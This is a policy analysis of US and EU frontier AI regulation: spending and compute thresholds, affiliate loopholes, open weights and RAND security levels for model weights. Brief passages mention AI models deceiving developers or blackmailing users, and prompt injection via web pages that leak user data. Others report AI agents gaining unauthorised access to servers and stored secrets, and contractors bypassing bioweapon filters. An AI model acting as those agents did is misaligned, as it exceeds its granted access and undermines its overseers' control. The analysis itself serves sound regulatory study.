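Of the four premises, this one depends least on how the technology develops. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had argued instead, in April 2025, that the most advanced models need separate treatment because of their own characteristics, "not their creators (who vary considerably) or their users". But the company that holds an algorithm is the one that can prevent its theft, so a regulator has reason to inspect the company even though a stolen algorithm causes harm only once somebody trains a model with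 it.

A hybrid law could impose the same duties, so the premise does not settle what should trigger them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, suggests such a hybrid, which would base requirements on training compute but place duties on the companies, including cybersecurity measures to prevent model theft.

### The incentive not to look for dangers

Instead of relying on proxies for danger, legislators could write a law that covers models with dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. The law would also discourage testing, because a developer that found a dangerous capability would become subject to regulation, while one that ran no tests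 would not. The public relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, so less testing would leave everyone less informed.

The strength of this incentive depends on who does the testing. Bommasani and colleagues see promise for safety policy in thresholds based on risk evaluations, partly because outsiders may be able to reproduce the results. But they also warn, citing New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, that if companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't. If a government laboratory or an IVO tested every developer's models, a developer would gain nothing by staying ignorant. But the law would first have to specify whose models to test, which would require another trigger, such as spending or compute. The premise is therefore a strong objection to using dangerous capability as the only trigger, but a much weaker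 objection to using it to add duties for developers whom the law already covers.

The same distinction applies to a proposal from the Center for Data Innovation, which wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by their risk-relevant capabilities and update the definition over time. Developers would have little reason to avoid testing if officials applied the definition using their own evidence, but would again have an incentive to avoid it if officials relied on what each developer had found.

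In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that it might be reasonable to place certain requirements on any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities or tendencies, provided that legislators are cautious about the evidence. Their own disclosure rule still leaves companies some incentive not to test for dangers, since a company that hasn't tested has no discoveries to report. Requiring the company to list its tests helps, because a regulator can then notice which ones are missing.

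### The reach and timing of rules for uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules reach too many people, citing mainly Texas's HB 1709. The bill defined a decision so broadly that, on their reading, a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Using a language model to help draft the job description might also have required one. They expect such laws to make companies leave decisions about AI to senior management, which would slow the experimentation that helps people find good uses for a new technology.

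Proponents argue that some dangers, such as deception, can arise during training, before customers use the model. Customers can seldom detect or correct a model's tendency to deceive, and they may be the ones deceived. It therefore makes little sense to make users responsible for managing the risk that an AI system will blackmail them.

The argument about timing is stronger than the argument about reach. HB 1709 would have been burdensome, but it covered simple software as well as frontier models and a long list of services, so it doesn't show that every use-based rule must be. A law about a single dangerous use would affect far fewer people. Tech Policy Press' *Why context not compute is the key to AI governance* defends rules based on context and data, and warns that strict compute thresholds could hold back low-risk work in fields such as climate modelling and public health. Ball and Ramakrishnan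 largely avoid that problem because their sample clause counts only research on broadly capable AI. They also accept that some use-based rules may be warranted. Such rules would still be needed for a bank that relied carelessly on a well-run developer's model.

### Banks and drugs

American law regulates many financial institutions largely as companies, with requirements that vary by size, but regulates medicines drug by drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how much a company can affect a product's safety after selling it. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of anything its manufacturer does next. Drug development also changes little from year to year, while frontier AI development changes quickly.

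The comparison with banks works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because its safety, like a bank's, depends on continuous work by the company. The company can alter the weights, loosen a safeguard or stop watching for abuse, and the change reaches every customer at once. Attackers also keep finding new methods, such as planting instructions on a web page that trick an AI agent into revealing a user's private data.

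Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the comparison with drugs fits better, because improving the developer's management cannot make the copies safer. Published weights are harder to control than a drug in one way, because users can modify them. A dangerous tendency that arose in training also stays with a model wherever it runs, and a well-managed company may not know about it. Even finance isn't regulated purely at the entity level. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that consumer protection laws govern certain financial products.

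### What the argument leaves open

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not endorse a licence. They consider some meaningful transparency requirements prudent, but otherwise describe a range of duties without choosing among them. The range starts with disclosure, followed by written plans for managing risk and then internal structures to make sure the company follows them, such as independent auditors for its riskiest decisions. The strictest option is oversight like that of nuclear power, with continuous inspection, security clearances for staff and formal training for operators. Nuclear plants also need operating licences, but these cover a specific site rather than the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they may disagree with each other about the right duties, and note that they differ on whether regulation should replace liability for harm or make use of it.

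A law whose trigger is the company still has to address models. A developer that must report dangerous capabilities has to test for them, and an auditor who reviews a decision to release a model has to judge what that model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their regime would have to address many of the same issues as a model-based one. Someone who agrees with LawAI that the distinctive dangers come from models could therefore accept a company-based trigger and still want strict rules for models.

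Other critics focus on which companies a law would cover. A few weeks before the paper appeared, Bommasani and colleagues advised against generic thresholds for developers, such as the number of employees. These could miss small companies with influential models, like China's DeepSeek, and catch huge firms in other industries that were only trying AI out. A threshold based on spending on frontier AI research excludes those huge firms, but it could still miss small developers if dangerous models became cheap to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach might then be inadequate on its own.

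Some advocates of lighter regulation object more to broad coverage than to regulating frontier companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in October 2026 that Anthropic's draft bill, which has a 10^25 FLOP threshold, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he later said the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models and warned that it could give well-funded laboratories an advantage. A high spending threshold would address much of the complaint about coverage, but not any objection to the duties themselves.

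## Which developers are covered: spending, revenue and compute thresholds

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's financial accounts to decide whether to regulate it, while American legislators have mostly started with the compute used to train a model. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a company is covered if it trains a model above a compute threshold, and its revenue then determines whether it has the heavier duties. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in Congress in July 2026 adds a spending test to this design. These are hybrid triggers, because a company's size matters only once it has crossed the compute threshold.

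### How a trigger is built

A threshold needs a number and rules about what to count, which companies' figures to add together and over what period. If drafters use two measures, they must also decide whether a company has to meet both or only one, and that choice can matter more than the numbers. Someone also needs the power to change the numbers when they go out of date.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It is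 "very large" if, over the same period, revenue exceeded $5 billion and spending reached $10 billion. These tests apply on the first day of each month, so a company can change tier mid-year.

The spending test counts money paid for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. A developer therefore can't reduce its total by recording a cluster of chips as an asset and spreading the cost over several years. Running a finished model for customers doesn't count, so a company that uses one data centre for both purposes would have to divide the cost, and would have some reason to attribute as much as possible to serving customers. Spending on security and evaluation does count, which gives a developer just below a threshold a slight reason to spend less on both. Casper, Bailey and Schreier's exemption for risk-reduction work would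 avoid this.

The amounts are totals over 36 months, so $1 billion averages $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause. The top tier averages $3.3 billion a year, more than three times their figure. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post by the Canary Institute on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier. Companies in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

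### The figures in each law and proposal

| Law or proposal | Compute test | Money test | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, 2025 | None | Over $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI last calendar year, or planned for this one | Company only |
| California, SB 53 | One model above 10^26 operations | For the heavier duties, over $500 million in revenue last calendar year, including affiliates | Hybrid |
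| New York, RAISE Act as amended | One model above 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Hybrid |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Definition close to California's | Definition close to California's | Hybrid |
| European Union, AI Act | A general-purpose model above 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk | None | Model only |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: frontier developer | One model above 10^26 | None | Model only |
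| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: large | One model above 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Hybrid |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: very large | One model above 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hybrid |

The three state laws resemble each other because legislators copied from one another. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, defined "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" largely as the state laws do, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ArcaMax reported that the draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft.

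The state thresholds would have mattered less if Congress had passed the July version of the bill, which would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. A developer could therefore have to check whether it is covered under several sets of thresholds at once.

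The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and less rigid. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are equivalent. Both decisions require evidence about the model, whereas a regulator can apply every other test in the table using accounts and training records.

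### Developers with no revenue

The June draft relied on revenue alone to decide which developers it covered, so a well-funded company with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties. In a post, the Canary Institute called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He left to start Safe Superintelligence, which the institute said was worth $32 billion. The July text removed the revenue requirement from the lowest tier, and the institute said this fixed the problem.

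The fix is only partial, because the two higher tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $15 billion over three years and earned $10 million would stay in the lowest tier, despite spending 15 times the amount required of a large developer. It wouldn't have to register, since registration starts at the large tier, and its main routine duty would be to publish a report when it released a model to outsiders. If it used its models only internally, it would have nothing to file until a serious incident occurred. Requiring either revenue or spending, rather than both, would close the gap. It would also bring in companies with modest spending and large revenues from other businesses, though only those that had trained a model above 10^26 operations.

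A revenue test has some merit because auditors already check revenue and a company with customers can usually afford a compliance department. But revenue measures how well a developer sells its models, which has little to do with how dangerous they are before release. California's test for large developers has the same weakness.

### Three companies under two triggers

Three hypothetical companies show how much the choice of trigger matters. Each has spent money at a steady rate for three years, all of it on broadly capable AI.

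| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and development | $4 billion a year | $2 billion a year | $200 million a year |
| Revenue over 36 months | $9 billion | $1.2 billion | $30 million |
| Largest training run | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Very large | Not covered | Lowest tier |

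Both the sample clause and the FRONTIER Act cover Alder. Birch spends twice the sample clause's threshold but has no duties under the FRONTIER Act, because its largest run is below 10^26. Its model could still be more capable than Alder's if its researchers use compute more efficiently. Cedar is covered by the FRONTIER Act but not by the sample clause. It has trained a model above 10^26, perhaps by spending most of its budget on a single run.

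Birch could still come under the FRONTIER Act by training its existing model further. Another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring that model's total to 1.1 × 10^26. Birch would then qualify as a large developer, since its revenue and spending already exceed the amounts for that tier. The count would start again from zero for each new model it built from scratch.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which makes Birch's case realistic. One larger model would probably bring Anthropic under the FRONTIER Act. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, coverage depends on the company, but many of the duties apply to each "frontier model", which again means a model above 10^26 operations. A developer's safety framework must cover its frontier models, its release reports concern them, and the government's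 emergency orders restrict them. A very large developer could therefore build its best system with 9 × 10^25 operations and leave it out of its safety framework. Drafters could close this gap by applying the duties to all of a covered developer's general-purpose models, or at least to the most capable.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years.

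Bengio and colleagues cite a range of two to six for *g*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how governments might monitor AI training, uses three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and uses it to estimate efficiency gains of about sixfold a year. The table starts with a capability that takes exactly 10^26 operations.

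| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it improves sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of ten in a little over 15 months. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would therefore restore its original coverage for about 15 months at that rate, or about 25 months at the threefold rate.

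These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues treat capability as a single number, which they admit is a simplification, and an average across benchmarks may not track the ability a regulator is worried about. A small company may also not know the methods behind the leading developers' gains. The direction is well supported, though. Bengio and colleagues say that GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet a high-effort version of GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. That gap is about equal to a typical year of progress at the frontier.

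The July text would let the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware, and aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. As the calculation above shows, those improvements are usually a reason to lower the compute threshold, but doing so would require a new Act of Congress. In its post, the Canary Institute asks Congress to let officials lower the threshold instead of raising it.

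The bill's stated aim is for coverage to follow danger, which means the threshold has to fall as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop. Raising it would be reasonable if the purpose were to single out the leading companies. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold could gradually cover dozens of ordinary developers. Inflation and rising investment have the same effect on thresholds set in dollars. But Anthropic's disclosure weakens this case for raising the threshold, because a higher one would leave out more of the leading models. Congress could let officials move each number up or down, as the European Commission can with its compute threshold.

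### Splitting the company or the training run

A company could try to escape a spending threshold by splitting in two. If Alder moved half of its research into a sister company, each half would have spent $6 billion over 36 months, and neither would reach the $10 billion tier alone. Affiliate rules prevent this by combining the figures of companies under common control. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

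The definition in the July text refers to an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, it covers a subsidiary of Alder's subsidiary but not a subsidiary that Alder owns directly. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and a court might well read the definition more broadly, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

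The July text also doesn't define control. An investor with 40% of a developer's shares might have great influence over it without legally controlling it, and the investor's own AI spending would then not count toward the developer's total. A regulator would still know who the investor was, because a privately held large developer would have to name anyone who owns 5% or more of it.

Without an affiliate rule, the government would have to ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, which means treating two legally separate companies as one because their owners have abused the separation. American courts do this reluctantly. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company isn't liable for pollution from its subsidiary's chemical plant just because it owns and controls the subsidiary. The government had to justify piercing the veil or show that the parent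 had itself operated the plant. Such cases take years and depend on their facts, so veil piercing works better as a last resort against sham arrangements than as a way to decide quickly who must file a report.

Affiliate rules combine affiliates' money, but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent for compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an affiliate then improves it with another 3 × 10^25. The finished model used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and seems to count as a frontier model. It is less clear that either company is a frontier developer, since neither used more than 10^26 operations itself. Adding a sentence to the Act that attributes each company's compute to its affiliates would fix this.

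Paying a contractor to do the training is a less effective way to avoid coverage. The July text covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which should include a customer who orders a training run. The customer's payments also count towards its spending. The contractor would probably be covered as well.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a large model, then uses its answers to train a smaller one, which can gain much of the same ability with far less compute. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. A company-only trigger has less need for such a rule, because the developer's spending brings it under the law whatever the size of the model it releases.

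Evasion is also easier to notice in an industry this small. A company that spends billions on AI has investors, chip suppliers and hundreds of researchers, many of whom would know about a restructuring designed to avoid the law. Developers that fall below the thresholds without trying to are harder for a regulator to deal with.

### Developers below the line

A small developer's model can become dangerous after its release, for example when someone gives it better tools. Small developers can also catch up as hardware and algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, this would cut the cost of a given capability almost eightfold a year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $13 million next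 year and $1.6 million the year after. The full cost of research would be higher, because developers also pay for staff and failed experiments, but it could still be far below any of the spending thresholds.

Supporters of high thresholds can reply that the largest developers will usually reach a dangerous capability first, so regulating them gives the government warning. At the sixfold rate, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be about 15 months behind them, and one with a hundredth about 31 months. A government could use that time to prepare defences or extend the law. This estimate assumes that the leaders' methods spread immediately, so the real delay may be longer, but a theft of algorithms or weights would shorten it. The warning is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and a regulator that can raise thresholds but not lower them could not respond by widening the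 law's coverage.

The alternative is to also cover developers whose models meet a capability test. Draft legislation from Sen. Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by capability, with no compute or spending figure. The definition covers a model, or a system that combines several, if it performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or could do so after modification. It would include a small model made dangerous by fine-tuning, and the pairs of models that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan. But officials can't apply it without evaluating models, and since almost any capable model might be dangerous after enough modification, developers would find it hard to know whether the law covered them.

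Officials could use the two tests together. Spending or compute would determine which developers have continuous duties, and a finding about a model's capabilities would occasionally bring in a smaller developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for something similar in the footnote about models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities. The July text has no provision for adding smaller developers this way. Even its emergency orders apply only to frontier models, so the Secretary of Commerce couldn't use them to stop a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

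### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from any of these laws. The U.S. House of Representatives text treats the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new report at or before the release. The trigger doesn't carry over to a company that downloads and runs the weights, because that company has trained nothing and may spend very little, even if it removes the safeguards.

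It is less clear whether someone who fine-tunes the copy is covered. Suppose a university slightly fine-tunes an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The July text counts the original run towards the new model's total, so the new model is above the threshold. Whether the university is a frontier developer depends on whether fine-tuning counts as training a frontier model, and on whether the compute has to be the university's own. Under a broad reading, a university department would have the reporting duties of an AI company. A well-funded company could make major changes to an open model without taking on those duties if the text is read narrowly.

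The European Commission's guidelines are clearer. As a general guide, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, so the university would need to use about 7 × 10^25 operations before it was covered. The rule protects small users well, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so it wouldn't identify the people most likely to make an open model dangerous.

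### Foreign developers and relocation

The July text applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model. A Chinese or French developer that sold access to American customers would be covered even if it trained the model at home. The European Union also covers foreign companies that offer models on its market, and generally requires them to appoint a representative in the Union whom officials can contact.

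For the same reason, an American developer would gain little by moving its headquarters abroad. It would keep its duties for as long as it did business in the United States. A laboratory that sells nothing could threaten to leave more credibly, since it has no customers to lose, but it would still need chips, electricity and researchers willing to move. American controls on chip exports also limit where it could go.

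Enforcing the Act against a foreign developer is harder than covering one. The Act's civil penalties run up to $1 million a day for each breach of the reporting and verification duties, and up to $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order. These penalties matter to a company with American assets or sales, but a court can't easily collect them from one that has neither. A spending threshold is also hard to verify, because a regulator in Washington may have no way to check what a private company in Hangzhou spends on research. Training compute is no easier to confirm from abroad if the company won't show its records.

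A foreign developer can publish a model's weights online without any staff, customers or bank account in the United States, and American companies can be running the model within hours. The government could still regulate those companies through rules on hosting or on particular uses, but this would not reach the developer.

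## Security conditions: protecting model weights, algorithms and premises

A security condition would require a developer to protect its models and research from theft and tampering in order to keep its licence. This seems to be the easiest licence condition to enforce without testing a model. Deciding how much security to require is harder, because that depends on what a thief could do with the model.

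### What a developer has to protect

Model weights are the most obvious target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with about 30 experts, explains that whoever holds the weights can run the model without safeguards or monitoring, at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. But weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. They can take up terabytes, so a thief has to move a great deal of data unnoticed, and most staff can work with a model through software that doesn't let them copy the weights.

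Algorithmic secrets are the techniques that let a developer train a better model with the same resources. If efficiency triples each year, someone who steals two years of a rival's discoveries might need only about a ninth of the compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that these secrets exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and that an employee can give one away in a short conversation.

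The data centres and software used for training need protection against sabotage as well as theft. Someone who tampers with a training run could give the model hidden behaviour without taking anything.

The attackers include criminal gangs, employees and foreign intelligence services. The 2024 study identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A developer that guards its main copy perfectly can still have the model stolen if there is a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

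### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attackers that a system could probably resist.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
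| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Software that prevents copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret information, eight independent layers |

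At SL3, employees can use the weights only through an interface designed to prevent copying, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. Staff review these actions by hand while software looks for unusual ones. Guards search the data centre for intruders and unauthorised devices. A well-funded outside team, which can see the system's design and code, tries to break in and tests what a malicious employee could do.

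At SL4, the developer adds safeguards beyond software, such as hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying them takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The developer also bans personal devices near these machines, occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets its investors.

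An inspector could check almost all of these measures without running the model, but whether they would work is much less certain. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data work. RAND warned that its lists were not a compliance regime, so a regulator couldn't simply copy them into a licence.

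RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at detailed requirements for data centres, and the think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national programme to reach SL5.

### Where developers stand

Anthropic has applied what it calls ASL-3 protections to its most capable models since May 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says it aims to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal weights, but cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In 2025 xAI said its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of such statements, called xAI's claim very implausible and noted that the company had not justified it.

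*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from June 2026, estimates that frontier companies are at roughly SL3. But in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would not meet SL2. A licensing authority could replace such estimates with inspections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once AI can substitute for scarce weapons experts or automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic does not commit to reaching SL4 if other developers do not. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argues that it might fall behind if competitors did not match some of its commitments. A licence would address this concern among American developers by holding them all to the same requirement, but it would not bind foreign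 rivals.

### What current law requires

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no minimum strength for that protection, so a developer that honestly described weak security and kept to its description could comply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

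The July 2026 House text of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, has a similar clause on weights, but it would also require the Under Secretary for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The Under Secretary could demand particular measures or only tell companies what to describe. An outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework, and an IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate.

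The auditor could examine systems, interview staff and read unredacted records, though the developer could require it to do so on the premises and without taking notes. The clauses on what officials would see conflict. One gives the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions, but another gives officials the audit report in redacted form. The conflict matters for security because developers are especially likely to redact details about it.

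A developer would have to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. SB 53, as signed in 2025, treats such access as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a Californian developer's best model without triggering that part of the definition. Neither SB 53's definition nor the one behind the 72-hour requirement mentions stolen algorithms.

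### Facility clearances

American companies that handle classified information need a facility clearance, which is much closer to a security licence. The main rules are in a federal regulation, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. A company must need classified information for its work, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for the clearance.

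The company then discloses its ownership and foreign ties and signs a security agreement with the government. Its senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat programme must all obtain personal clearances. If foreign investors have too much influence, the company must first limit that influence, for example by putting American directors in control of the classified work.

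Keeping classified material on the premises requires a further approval. Federal rules for Top Secret documents specify the type of container and give a short list of additional controls to choose from, such as an inspection every two hours or an alarm that brings a response within 15 minutes. The company must also inspect itself every year, report any loss or suspected compromise, and admit government inspectors. If they find serious failings, the government can revoke the clearance or invalidate it, which generally bars the company from new classified work until it fixes the failings.

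An inspector under these rules can time the response to an alarm, whereas an official under SB 53 can ask only whether the company did what it promised. Congress would still have to adapt the clearance system for AI developers by replacing sponsorship with a duty to apply and deciding how to treat foreign researchers, since personal clearances normally require US citizenship. A model that serves millions of customers online is also harder to secure than a document.

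### How an inspector would check compliance

An inspector would start with a list of every copy of the weights and everyone who can access them, because every later check would miss a copy left off the list. Each kind of evidence misses some problems.

| Evidence | What the inspector does | What the inspector could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Compares entries with the list of authorised people, and makes a test access to see whether it appears | Access through a system that keeps no log |
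| Penetration test | Hires specialists to try to break in | Methods that only a state possesses |
| Staff vetting | Checks that the company has screened everyone with access, including contractors | Someone who becomes disloyal later |
| Physical inspection | Visits without warning and examines doors, guards and machines | Copies held elsewhere |
| Breach reports | Compares them with the company's internal records | Breaches that nobody noticed |

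Penetration tests are the most direct evidence that the measures work together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the attackers that a nuclear power plant must repel, and stages a mock attack on each plant at least every three years. An AI regulator could similarly choose an attacker from RAND's scale and hire a team to try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights. RAND already includes attempts to extract weights among its SL4 measures.

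Inspectors could also check that nobody had replaced or altered a model. Anthropic has built a prototype that verifies whether a system's outputs come from a specific set of weights, though this check does not measure what the model can do. As part of this work, Anthropic began digitally signing its internal model traffic, which revealed one harmless fault.

### Leaks and unauthorised access

By 2024, RAND had counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with researchers, and a Mistral model that an employee of an early customer leaked in January 2024. Better security at the developers' own data centres would not have prevented either leak, because both developers had already given outsiders the weights.

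People can also misuse a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which Anthropic discovered in April 2026 after an outside tip. The contractors used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The flaw exposed Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights or customer data.

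The Next Web also reported a failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use turned off the biological filters and the logging of flagged conversations. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and many of the vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even a low-level attacker. An inspector who read only the existing logs would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic later used one of its models to screen every message people sent during those months. Staff then read 62 of the conversations it flagged, plus 30 chosen at random from deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on the company's disclosures.

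Developers have also exposed other secrets through ordinary office work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. Anthropic released 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Neither incident would count as a theft of weights under the FRONTIER Act.

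Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by using the public service. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could resemble ordinary customers. To prevent such copying, a licence would need conditions on how developers screen customers and watch for coordinated accounts.

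AI agents are a new kind of insider threat. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a misconfigured test environment run by a third party led to three cases of unauthorised access by Claude models. Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that by September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar pressed Anthropic to say which events it had disclosed to any government body. A regulator with a right to breach reports would learn of such events without having to ask.

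### What security costs

Strong security slows research. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity it would lose, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had not put the same effort into the physical security that would accompany such a network.

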